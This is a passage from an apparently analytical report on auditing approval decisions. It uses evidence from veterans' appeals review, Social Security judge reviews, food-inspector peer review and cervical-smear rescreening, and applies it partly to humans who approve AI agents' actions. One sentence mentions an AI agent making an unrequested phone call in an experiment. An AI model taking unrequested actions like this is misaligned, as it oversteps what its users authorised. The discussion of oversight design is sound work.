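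Part of the variation between hospitals may come from what managers did with the records, which the researchers could not observe. *Hand hygiene behavior change*, a review with a pilot study, describes earlier research in which hand-washing rates stayed low under electronic monitoring alone and rose only when individual staff received feedback. Breaks in monitoring may help too. Becker's ASC Review's *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene* describes a rehabilitation unit in Toronto that ran its system in three rounds, six months apart. Dispenser use rose when monitoring was in place, declined as it continued, and stopped declining when a new round began. Evidence from one unit is not conclusive, but an employer could test this cheaply by auditing approvals more heavily in some months than in others, without ever stopping the audits completely.

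### From invented pledges to unread approvals

The call-centre experiment is the best evidence that the prospect of an audit changes behaviour at work, but an invented pledge is much easier to detect than a careless approval. Head office can detect an invented pledge by phoning the person who supposedly made it, whereas an approval given without reading the item looks fine to an auditor if the item is sound.

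This makes the same audit rate far weaker. A visible rate of 10% gave each invented pledge a one-in-ten chance of exposure, but if 1% of items are bad, an outcome audit of 10% exposes at most one skipped check in a thousand. For a caller, that would be like a visible rate of 0.1%, which is closer to the rate at the zero-audit site than to any of the others. An employer who copied the call centres' 10% rate could therefore end up with audits that feel to approvers like no auditing.

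Planted errors and process audits don't depend on how many real items are bad, so the call-centre results apply better to them. But the hospital badges could detect only that someone had used the dispenser, not how well they had washed their hands.

Motives also differ, since the callers knew they were inventing pledges, while an approver's attention may simply drift. The hand-washing research suggests that tiredness matters even when the duty is simple and familiar. UCLA Anderson Review describes a separate study of more than 4,000 caregivers, whose compliance fell from 43% at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35% at the end.

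The coin job is more like checking than fundraising is, because the students made mistakes mainly when they didn't look carefully enough. They improved only when three-quarters of their pay was at risk. Few employers could impose that penalty on an approver for missing three errors. The €1 penalty would be much easier to impose, but it didn't improve the quality of the work.

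## Sampled review of judges and other official decision-makers

A judge who signs a decision someone else drafted resembles an approver more closely than a fundraiser or a nurse does. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals employs such judges, and for nearly 15 years it sent a random share of their draft decisions to a team of reviewers. This review program is the closest available test of whether sampled review improves official decisions.

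### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board hears appeals from veterans after the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) turns down a claim, usually for disability compensation. Staff attorneys write the decisions and judges sign them. A veteran who loses can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the VA. The court can uphold or reverse the decision, but it usually sends the case back to the Board to decide again.

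The judges have little time to check what they sign. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion piece by two researchers who studied the Board, puts the workload at 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told them, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed," and said the rush made him sign decisions he would once have refused to sign.

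The Board began scoring the accuracy of its decisions in fiscal year 1998, according to *Veterans' Benefits*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Board randomly picked 5–10% of its judges' drafts, and full-time staff attorneys checked them for legal errors before the Board issued them. When the attorneys found an error, they sent the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

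*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the review worked. Because the Board chose drafts at random, the reviewed cases should have been about as difficult as the rest, so any later difference would come from the review. The study found no appreciable difference in how often veterans appealed the decisions or how often the court sent them back. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

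Passing the review was also weak evidence that a decision was sound. Veterans appealed decisions that an attorney had declared free of errors about as often as decisions that nobody had reviewed. When they appealed a decision declared free of errors, the court reversed it or sent it back about three-quarters of the time.

### The 94% accuracy rate

For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. This rate was the share of sampled drafts in which the review programme's attorneys found no error. In 2018 the Board decided 62% more cases than the year before and still reported 94% accuracy.

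The 94% and the three-quarters of appealed decisions that failed in court describe different groups of cases. Veterans appeal only a small share of decisions, presumably those with the most obvious problems. At a November 2023 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), the Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, testified that veterans leave over 92% of its decisions unappealed. If they appeal 8% and the court sends back 80% of those, it sends back only about 6% of all decisions, which is compatible with 94% accuracy.

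The flaw in this defence is counting every unappealed decision as correct. About a third of the Board's decisions grant the veteran at least some relief, so many of those veterans have no reason to appeal. Others may give up because an appeal means finding a lawyer and waiting years.

Comparing findings on the same decisions avoids this problem. SIEPR's piece reports that the Board's attorneys found defective reasoning in them one-sixth as often as the court did. Even if the judges had corrected every explanation the attorneys criticised, most of those the court objected to would have remained. The programme was therefore unlikely to produce a large correction effect.

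### Why the reviewers found so few errors

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the same reviews to improve its decisions and to produce the accuracy rate by which Congress judged it. Every error the attorneys reported gave a judge the chance to fix a decision but also lowered that rate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) adds that the Board's performance measures affected its funding, and that it counted errors in an extremely deferential way.

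One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office. He told Stanford News that some of the Board's most talented attorneys had spent their time on "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. In *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication*, Gailmard and Ho (2025) go further, writing of manipulation to manufacture high accuracy rates.

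Random selection shows that the reviews didn't work, but the evidence for this motive is weaker, because it comes from documents, interviews and the experience of a former insider. Reviewers may also have deferred because judges are supposed to be independent, and a staff attorney who second-guesses a judge's reading of the evidence may be overstepping. A lenient standard could have grown out of that concern without anyone intending to improve the figures, although the Board then had a strong reason to keep it. Auditors can pass bad work for other reasons too, even when no public statistic depends on it.

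The Board also disputes that the court's actions fairly measure the Board's mistakes. Arnold told the House subcommittee that 78% of the appeals filed each year go back to the Board without a judge of the court seeing them. Lawyers for the two sides agree to send these cases back, which he compared to a legal settlement, and the veteran's lawyer can then claim fees. When the court's judges rule on the merits, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse one or two dozen. Arnold added that relatively few veterans get a higher monthly payment after their case goes back.

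The subcommittee's chairman, Morgan Luttrell, was unconvinced. He cited the court's statement that only 5% of the Board's denials on appeal in fiscal year 2022 were legally correct. Court officials also told GAO that when the two sides agree to send a case back, the department is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error or a need for more information.

Arnold's figures limit what one can conclude about the veterans. When the court sends a case back, it is usually because the Board explained its decision inadequately, and a better explanation may lead to the same denial. Sending a case back is therefore more like a finding from a process audit than from an outcome audit, and it doesn't show how many veterans wrongly lost benefits. But this does little to excuse the reviewers, who were also supposed to look for inadequate explanations and missed most of those the court found.

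### What random selection can and cannot measure

The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed drafts measures only the correction effect. Suppose the court would have sent back 10 of every 100 decisions if the Board had reviewed nothing, and that the possibility of review made judges careful enough to reduce this to 8. Judges could not predict which drafts the Board would pick, so they would have had to take this extra care with all of them. Reviewed and unreviewed decisions would then both be sent back at a rate of 8 in 100, and the comparison would show no benefit even though the programme had prevented a fifth of the failures.

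To measure the deterrence effect, the Board would have had to expose some judges to more review than others. The fundraising company did this when it gave its call centres different visible audit rates, and the hospitals came close by introducing their badges at different times. The Board drew its random sample from all its judges, so every judge faced the prospect of review.

The programme probably deterred little carelessness, though. A judge who decides 25 to 30 cases a week signs roughly 1,400 decisions a year. At a 5% audit rate the attorneys would review about 70 of them, and with a 94% accuracy rate they would find errors in about four. The judge would receive a memorandum about each and could disregard it. Judges had much more to fear from falling behind on their caseload. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the audit rate was respectable, but the reviewers seldom recognised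 an error and the penalty was close to zero.

Errors should have been easier to correct because the attorneys read the drafts before the Board issued them, so a judge could fix a mistake before it affected anyone. An audit after approval is often too late to prevent the harm, because the agent has already deleted the file or the claimant has already gone without the money. Despite reviewing decisions earlier, the Board's programme did not improve the reviewed cases, which suggests that the obstacles were finding the errors and getting judges to act on them.

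A stricter programme might have done better on both counts. The study is strong evidence against lenient reviews that the people being audited can ignore, but only weak evidence against sampled review in general.

### What government auditors found later

GAO examined a later version of the programme and found many of the same weaknesses. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) presented the findings to the House subcommittee at the November hearing. Board officials said that reviewing attorneys looked only for "undebatable" errors. If an attorney thought they had found one, the team's chief and most of its members had to agree before a memorandum could go to the judge. The judge could then correct the error, ask the Board to reconsider it or do nothing.

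The Board did not track which of these the judges did, so it had no record of how many known errors it corrected before the decisions reached veterans. Officials told GAO they weren't sure tracking this would be useful, because judges have the final say on benefits.

The Board published its accuracy rate to one decimal place, but one official calculated it and nobody checked the calculations. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, so it could not reproduce the rate for those years. It also supplied two versions of another data set that didn't match. One version had 208 errors for fiscal year 2020 and the other had 199. The difference is small, and nothing in Curda's testimony suggests that anyone altered the data deliberately.

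The sample size also suggests that measurement was the main purpose. The Board reviewed about 300 drafts a month, which it considered enough to estimate each month's accuracy to within five percentage points. It decided around 100,000 cases a year, so it reviewed less than 4% of them. An office that only wants to estimate its accuracy needs few extra reviews when its output doubles. But each judge's chance of review then falls by almost half, which probably weakens any deterrent effect.

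Meanwhile, the court sent back all or part of over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed between fiscal years 2019 and 2022. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations. The Board had not analysed the underlying causes. Some judges and attorneys told GAO they learned more from an unofficial staff blog about court rulings than from the Board's notices.

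GAO recommended that the Board write down how it calculates the accuracy rate, monitor what judges do with the reviewers' feedback, investigate the causes of common errors, and study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board rejected the last recommendation because it thought pressure for consistency would threaten the judges' independence.

The Board has since made some changes. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the web page where the agency tracks its recommendations, notes that more than one official has been involved in the calculation since January 2024. In June 2024 the Board said that judges must now respond to the reviewers' memorandum in writing, stating whether they agree and whether they are correcting the error. Judges can still refuse to correct it. The page lists all four recommendations as open and gives no evidence that the decisions have improved.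 Its latest dated update is from October 2024.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2025 would require the Board to have a quality assurance programme. The last action listed in Open States' *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025* (2025) is a subcommittee hearing twelve days after the bill was introduced.

Outside scrutiny might have prevented the original problem, but a legal duty to run a review programme would not have, since the Board already had a programme. Ho and colleagues needed freedom-of-information requests and the help of the former review chief to show that it wasn't working. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* describes a 2021 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference called on agencies to disclose how they run their quality reviews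 and to consider releasing anonymised data, so that outsiders can check whether the reviews have any effect.

### Auditing only the decisions to grant

There is precedent for the Board's worry about judicial independence. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefit schemes, once reviewed its judges in a way that gave them a reason to deny claims. In 1980 Congress told the agency to start reviewing the decisions of the judges who hear appeals from rejected applicants. The programme became known as the Bellmon review, after Senator Henry Bellmon, who proposed it.

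The agency had some reason to think that its judges were too generous. In 1982 it reported to Congress on a sample of about 3,600 cases. The judges had granted 64% of the claims, while the agency's Appeals Council, which reviews the judges' decisions, would have granted 48%. These figures don't show which of them was right.

When the agency set up its regular reviews, it examined decisions to grant claims by judges who granted an unusually high share, but it did not target judges who denied an unusually high share.

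Reviewing only grants gives a self-interested judge a reason to deny doubtful claims. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a claimant does not qualify, and the agency reviews a quarter of the judge's grants and catches every mistake. Granting the claim then carries a 5% chance of a reprimand, while denying it carries none, even though the claimant probably deserves the money. The judge can also get out of the review programme entirely by granting fewer claims. Reading more carefully might reduce the number of mistaken grants, but denying doubtful claims takes less effort.

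An association of the judges sued, and in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984) a federal court in Washington found that the agency's focus on how many claims judges granted had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". The court thought this could have undermined the judges' independence, but it did not order the agency to stop, because the agency had by then moved away from selecting judges for review in this way. The ruling is evidence of pressure on the judges, but not of how many claims they denied because of it.

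There was a reasonable argument for concentrating on grants. Claimants can appeal denials, but nobody appeals a grant, so a mistaken one would never come to light without agency review. If appeals put enough pressure on judges who deny too many claims, reviewing grants might merely restore the balance.

Later evidence suggests that appeals within the agency were not very good at this. In *Reviewing Administrative Review*, Hausman (2020) examined nearly 4 million decisions by Social Security judges and the Appeals Council from 2010 to 2014. On average, the Council did not distinguish between the decisions of harsh and generous judges, even though harsh judges presumably turn down more people who deserve benefits, so the Council should find fault with their denials more often. Hausman blames the Council's rules, which prevent it from reassessing the facts as a whole but force it to reverse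 decisions over harmless errors. Being fairer to claimants therefore did little to help a judge avoid reversal.

Audits of approvals can become one-sided in the same way. An approval leads to an action that somebody may later complain about, whereas a wrongly rejected request often goes unnoticed. An auditor who samples only approvals will find the harmful ones but miss the useful actions that the approver blocked. An approver's measured error rate can then improve just because they reject more requests.

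Social Security later tried gentler methods. According to Curda, the agency mapped how often each kind of error occurred across its judges, which helped it tell whether a mistake was one judge's habit or a widespread misunderstanding. Since 2011 judges have had an electronic tool called "How MI Doing?" that lets them compare their figures with their colleagues' and look up why earlier decisions were sent back. It covers speed and output as well as quality, so a judge could also take it as a hint to work faster.

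### When food inspectors reviewed each other

A trial among food inspectors produced a much better result than the Board's programme. The public health department of Seattle and King County randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to more than four months of peer review (Ho 2017, *Does Peer Review Work?*). Pairs of inspectors visited restaurants and other food businesses together, recorded health code violations separately, and then discussed their disagreements. The department also used these disagreements to choose topics for weekly training sessions and to write guidance on the most confusing rules.

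In the paired visits, two inspectors saw the same kitchen on the same day and disagreed 60% of the time, which shows how much depended on the inspector. Reading one inspector's report to see whether it looked reasonable would not have revealed that disagreement. The Board's attorneys reviewed the judges' drafts in much the same way.

Peer review also changed how inspectors worked when they were alone. Across more than 28,000 ordinary inspections, those in the peer-review group found and scored 17–19% more violations than the others. Results also appeared to vary less between inspectors. Randomly assigning inspectors to peer review made it possible to detect this wider benefit. The Board's programme randomly selected cases instead. If the Board had randomly assigned half of its judges to review, it could have looked for a similar improvement in drafts that nobody reviewed.

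Ordinary deterrence probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the inspectors were discussing the rules with equals who could not penalize them. They may have learned what the rules meant or picked up habits from more thorough colleagues. Some may have worked harder to avoid looking careless in front of a peer. The trial combined paired visits with training and guidance, so it can't separate these explanations. It also counted violations without checking whether each one was real, so inspectors could have become stricter without becoming more accurate.

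Even so, the trial suggests that peer review could help approvers who look at an item but miss what is wrong with it. A penalty won't help them, but a colleague who has judged the same item independently can point out what they missed. Peer review is expensive because two people do the work of one, and it would be hard to arrange for someone who approves hundreds of requests a day. An employer could still use it for a small sample, particularly where approvers disagree about the standard. It is less likely to work on people who have stopped looking altogether, since they will probably look carefully while a colleague is beside them and stop again when the colleague leaves.

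## Choosing which approvals to audit and judging them again

The Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed enough drafts to estimate its overall accuracy, but too few to learn much about any one judge. Most employers who audit approvals will have the same problem, because an auditor can judge only a small share of the items again. The audit's result depends on how many items the auditor picks, which ones, and how much the auditor knows about the first decision.

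### How many items to review

Let *e* be the share of an approver's approvals that are wrong. If the auditor picks *n* of them at random and recognises every wrong one, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 1% of an approver's approvals are wrong, the auditor must check 299 approvals for a 95% chance of finding an error. At three a day, that takes about 100 working days. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the wrong approvals, the number of approvals to check rises to 373.

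A clean result from a small sample is only weak evidence that an approver makes few errors. If the auditor reviews 60 approvals and finds nothing wrong, the approver's true error rate could still be almost 5%, because at a 5% rate the auditor would find no errors in a sample of that size about one time in twenty.

Finding an error doesn't prove that the approver is careless either. Suppose 1% of items deserve rejection. A rubber-stamper who approves everything has an error rate of 1%, while a careful approver who catches 80% of the bad items has an error rate of about 0.2%. If the auditor reviews 299 approvals from each, the chance of finding at least one error is 95% for the rubber-stamper and 45% for the careful approver. An employer that punished people for a single error would punish nearly half of its careful approvers within five months.

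Ranking approvers takes even longer. The auditor would need about 2,300 items from each approver to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of statistical significance, that someone with a 2% error rate is worse than someone with a 1% rate. At three items a day, that would take three years.

A team is much easier to judge than a single approver. If 20 approvers each have three items reviewed a day, the auditor reaches 299 reviews within a week, which is fast enough to tell whether the approval step is working at all. But a team's average can hide a bad approver, which matters because a few people did most of the cheating in the fundraising call centres. If one of the 20 approves everything and the other 19 catch 80% of bad items, the team's error rate is 0.24% instead of 0.20%, and no audit of a practical size would detect the difference.

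Outcome audits are therefore better for judging teams than individuals, unless errors are common. Reviewers can judge individuals much sooner with process audits, because skipped checks are usually more common than wrong approvals. If someone approves 30% of items without opening the documents and the log records this, reviewing nine of their approvals gives a 96% chance of finding at least one.

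Auditors can also check every approval quickly. In cervical screening, laboratory staff called screeners examine smears under a microscope for abnormal cells and pass the rest as negative. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, describes a recommendation that every smear passed as negative or judged inadequate get a second look of about 60 seconds. Research had found this as good at preventing missed abnormalities as re-reading 10% of the negative smears at normal speed. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a Montreal laboratory where staff took the quick look before the full examination, spending 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 routine smears. The laboratory used the results to measure how many abnormalities each screener caught.

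An auditor who can see what an AI agent's one-line command does can probably reconsider it in a minute, but a benefits claim with thousands of pages of exhibits would take far longer.

### Random samples and targeted samples

Auditors can try to find more errors by concentrating on the items most likely to contain them, but the evidence that this works is limited. Nosé, Fatheree and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology*, reviewed the research on having a second pathologist re-read diagnoses and found only one study that compared targeted with random review.

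*Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, a summary from the US government health research agency AHRQ, describes a study of pathologists at one institution. Over five years, they re-read nearly 7,500 randomly selected cases and found errors in 2.6% of them. They then spent a year reviewing 380 cases from five specialties in which diagnosis is difficult, and found errors in 13.2%. Major errors, such as calling a malignant tumour benign, occurred in 0.4% of the random cases and 3.2% of the focused ones. The pathologists re-read about 275 random cases for each major error they found, compared with 32 focused cases.

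Nosé and colleagues rate this evidence as low quality. The institution ran the two kinds of review in different years, so other changes may have affected the result. Some of the additional errors may also have been ordinary disagreements, since competent pathologists are most likely to differ over difficult cases. Difficult specialties very likely do contain more errors, though, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

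Only the random review could show how often the institution's pathologists were wrong overall. Applying the 13.2% figure to all their work would have overstated the error rate about fivefold. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report by the US public health agency, likewise states that focused review of smears helps to find problem areas, but only random re-reading can measure a laboratory's rate of missed abnormalities or compare that rate with another laboratory's.

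A targeted sample can be misleading, as one state laboratory's results show. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* reports that reviewers disagreed with 0.7% of the laboratory's negative results in a random sample, 1.5% among high-risk patients, and 13.6% among smears taken in the five years before a serious diagnosis. Published estimates of the share of abnormalities that laboratories miss range from under 1% to 93%, and CDC attributes part of this range to studies that used targeted samples or calculated the rate incorrectly.

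The US rule for cervical smears combines random selection with selection by risk. CMS (2025), the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories, requires them to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that their screeners judged negative, before reporting the results. The laboratory must choose these cases at random but include some from patients with an above-average risk of cervical cancer.

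An auditor who samples risky approvals more heavily can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group by its share of all approvals. Suppose users approve 10,000 agent actions in a month, of which 500 are risky, such as deleting files or sending money. The auditor reviews 250 risky approvals and finds 20 wrong (8%), then reviews 250 of the others and finds 2 wrong (0.8%). Risky actions are 5% of the total, so the estimated overall error rate is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 1.2%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 22 in 500, or 4.4%, which is too high because risky actions make up half the sample.

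In this example, the auditor can expect about 40 wrong approvals among all the risky actions and 76 among the ordinary ones. An auditor who checked only risky actions would miss the larger group. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which used two AI judges to label tutors' answers, avoided a similar omission. Its researchers re-judged all 530 cases where the two judges disagreed and a random 100 where they agreed, since both judges could have made the same mistake.

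Targeting works only if the auditor can predict where the errors are. Goyal and Booth, in *Rescreening Practices of Negative Papanicolaou Tests With Positive Human Papillomavirus Test Result*, note that re-reading cervical smears finds more when the sample includes more high-risk cases. But Narkcham and Thrall (2021), in *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, examined 3,618 re-read smears with follow-up biopsies and concluded that re-reading smears because the patient has human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, finds little. A patient's risk of disease is not the same as the risk that the screener missed something. Similarly, a large payment may be costly to get wrong but easy to check. An employer should therefore compare the error rate in its targeted sample with the rate in its random one before relying on the targeting.

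### Why rejections need auditing too

An audit that covers only approvals lets approvers improve their record by rejecting more, as the Bellmon review of Social Security judges did. The auditor also can't calculate the catch rate properly without knowing how many bad items the approver caught.

CDC gives an example in which a laboratory reads 1,000 smears and calls 20 of them abnormal. Reviewers re-read the other 980 and find 5 more abnormal ones. The laboratory was right about 99.5% of the smears it passed, but it missed 5 of the 25 abnormal smears, or 20%. CDC suggests that a miss rate above 20% may indicate a problem.

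This calculation assumes that all 20 smears the laboratory called abnormal really were. If 5 of them were false alarms, the laboratory found 15 abnormal smears and missed 5, so its miss rate was 25%. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* explains that estimating the number of false alarms requires a separate sample of the positive results. The CMS rules require American laboratories to check for false alarms by having a supervisor confirm each cervical smear that a screener considers abnormal.

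Auditing rejections usually takes little work because there are so few. At a 97% approval rate, 1,000 items produce only 30 rejections, and reviewing all of them takes less work than reviewing 5% of the approvals. A 5% random sample of all 1,000 items would contain only one or two of those rejections.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

CMS tells laboratories to keep screeners from knowing which slides a colleague will re-read. If they did, they could read those slides carefully and rush the rest. The re-reading would then show their best work, which may be very different from their usual work.

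The accounting firm KPMG obtained this kind of warning. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of accounting firms' audits of companies listed in the US, and KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the regulator planned to inspect. They got help from people who worked at the regulator or had recently left it to join KPMG. They then reviewed some of those audits and revised the paperwork, although the firm had already issued its audit reports. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

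KPMG could improve its inspection results by revising only the audits on the list. The regulator had kept the selection secret from the public, but its own staff leaked it. An auditor of approvals can reduce this risk by choosing items only after the approver has decided. Before telling anyone which items are in the sample, the auditor can also save a copy of the log and of what the approver saw. An approver who learns of the selection then can't improve the audited record by adding a convincing reason or opening a document they had skipped.

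Selection can also become predictable by accident. In its 2002 review of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, GAO found that the Board's sampling method did not ensure that decisions from near the end of the fiscal year were included. GAO didn't think this had materially changed the accuracy rate for 2001. But a judge who noticed the gap could have rushed through the last few weeks of cases with little risk of review.

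### Blind re-decision

The simplest way to review a sample of decisions is to read each one and judge whether it looks acceptable, as the Board's attorneys did. In a blind re-decision, the auditor instead gets the information the approver had and records their own verdict before seeing the approver's.

People can put less effort into finding an answer when they have already seen one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when an AI system gave a confident prediction. They still generally gave the system's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. An auditor who sees "approved" may similarly look less hard without consciously deciding to trust the approver.

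The apparent source of the first verdict can also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a survey experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher a student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw answers that deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, and the others saw answers that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grader, and then asked what mark they would give.

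When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' marks differed from the correct mark by an average of 1.39 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average gap was slightly smaller with the AI label (1.81 points against 1.93), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

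The label made less difference than one might expect from the other figures. Even when teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake, they were still well over a point off the correct mark, which was easy to work out from the list. Part of this error may be due to the suggested 5, but the experiment can't show how much because no group marked the same answers without a suggestion. The teachers also marked just one invented exercise, and completing the survey earned only a €0.50 donation to charity. They may take more care over a real student's work, or less when they have a hundred exercises to mark.

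Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI grader was. This explanation is shaky because they asked the teachers about this only after the teachers had given their marks. The teachers also rated the AI grader as less able than a human grader on average, even when its mark was harsh.

This result is a reason to hide both the first decision and who or what made it from the auditor. It is also another reason to audit rejections. If people are more willing to let a harsh verdict stand when it comes from AI, a wrongly denied claim may be more likely to get past both the approver and an auditor who can see the recommendation.

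A blinded auditor should still see the useful facts about a case. Richardson (2015) compared smear readings made without the patient's HPV result with second readings that included it, on the theory that knowing about an infection might make screeners more meticulous. If the approver had a relevant test result, an auditor who lacks it is judging the case on different evidence.

When an auditor disagrees with an approver, the approver may still be right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 approvals are wrong, and an auditor who doesn't know the approver's verdicts rejects 8 of them along with 3% of the sound ones. That produces about 38 disagreements, and the approver was right in about 30 of them. A third person has to settle these cases, preferably without knowing which verdict was the auditor's.

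The person who settles disagreements can be influenced too. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos before seeing an AI judge's scores. A researcher then read the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary and decided on the correct scores. Because the commentary might have swayed the researcher, *EduPanel* also compared scores with an average of the experts' blind ratings, leaving out the highest and lowest for each item. An employer could do something similar on a smaller scale by having three people independently judge a few difficult items.

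Blind review is less common than its advantages suggest. Nosé and colleagues found that reviewers were unaware of the first diagnosis in only 21% of the pathology studies they examined. Blind review also doesn't always find many errors. *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* cites a blinded system in which two pathologists read each case and had major disagreements in 0.29% of them. That rate is slightly below the 0.4% that random review found at the institution in AHRQ's summary, though the two systems covered different cases and may have defined a major error differently.

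An auditor who wants to know whether the approver looked at the item needs to see the record of how long the approver spent on it and which documents they opened. If the auditor judges the item before seeing this record, the record can't influence the verdict.

### Hindsight and the need for a written standard

Auditors often know how a decision turned out, which the approver could not have known. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. Once an auditor knows that a command deleted a user's work, the command may look obviously dangerous, even if it resembled hundreds of harmless ones when the approver saw it.

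This may partly explain why the state laboratory's reviewers disagreed with so many of the smears that preceded a serious diagnosis. These patients were more likely to have had abnormal cells earlier, but a reviewer who knows that a patient later became ill may also search longer and count a doubtful cell as abnormal.

*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of 613 smears that laboratories had passed as negative before the patients were diagnosed with invasive cervical cancer. The auditors mixed in 1,226 other randomly selected smears so that the three experts who re-read the slides could not assume that any particular patient had developed cancer. An employer investigating a harmful approval could similarly mix it with several similar approvals that caused no trouble before giving them all to the auditor.

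The Polish auditors also depended on the laboratories to supply the slides, and received only 431 of the 613. The missing slides resembled the others in most recorded respects, but a laboratory that had made an embarrassing mistake on a slide would have had a reason to withhold it. Auditors of approvals should therefore have their own access to the records.

An auditor who doesn't know the outcome can still judge an approver unfairly by searching much harder than any approver could. CDC advises laboratories to re-read smears in the same way as the first time, because an exhaustive search doesn't reproduce normal screening. Re-reading them this way is the fairer test of whether the screener did the job properly. A longer search may be worthwhile if the aim is to protect patients, but the employer then shouldn't treat everything the auditor finds as evidence of carelessness.

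The auditor also needs a written standard, agreed before the audit, for what counts as an error. In one set of 3,477 smears listed by CDC, reviewers disagreed with 0.4% of the negative results when they counted only definite precancerous changes or cancer, and with 2.4% when they also counted cells of uncertain significance. CDC considers the broader definition suitable for a laboratory's internal reviews, but not for an outside regulator. Similarly, an employer could discuss doubtful cases with approvers but record only clear errors against them.

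A standard can also count mistakes that don't matter. In fiscal year 2001, the Board of Veterans' Appeals reported that 87% of its decisions were accurate. GAO calculated that the figure would have been 92% if the Board had left out format mistakes, which would not have led the court to overturn a decision or send it back. Leaving them out would have cut the recorded errors by more than a third, even though the decisions were the same.

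Error rates from different audits can't be compared unless the audits share a standard for what counts as an error. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* describes a review that found 81 different definitions of a major or significant discrepancy across 116 studies of pathologists' errors. A standard for AI agents would have to settle cases like the unrequested phone call to the airport in Yan's experiment.

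### Whether auditors agree with each other

An employer can test its standard by having two auditors judge the same items without consulting each other. The obvious measure is how often they agree, but this is misleading when nearly every item deserves approval. Suppose two auditors each approve 97% of 1,000 items and agree on 95% of them:

| | Second auditor approves | Second auditor rejects | Total |
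|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor approves | 945 | 25 | 970 |
| First auditor rejects | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

If the two auditors had each approved 97% of the items at random, they would both have approved 94.09% of the items (0.97 × 0.97) and both rejected 0.09% (0.03 × 0.03). They would have agreed on 94.18% of the items by chance, almost as often as they really did.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

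kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here it is (0.95 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.14. It is low because the auditors mostly rejected different items, and rejections are the verdicts that matter most in an audit. Each auditor rejected 30 items, but only 5 items were rejected by both.

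This happened in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024), where three former maths teachers checked whether an AI model had correctly labelled students' answers in 30 tutoring dialogues. All three gave the same verdict on a high proportion of the labels, but their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was low.

Kappa depends on the share of items that are bad as well as on the auditors' skill, so a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the auditors are bad at their job. If two auditors each reject 80% of bad items and 3% of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, their kappa is about 0.16 when 1% of the items are bad and about 0.61 when half are. Nosé and colleagues found kappas from 0.16 to 0.97 in 27 studies of agreement between pathologists, and differences in the mix of cases may account for part of that range.

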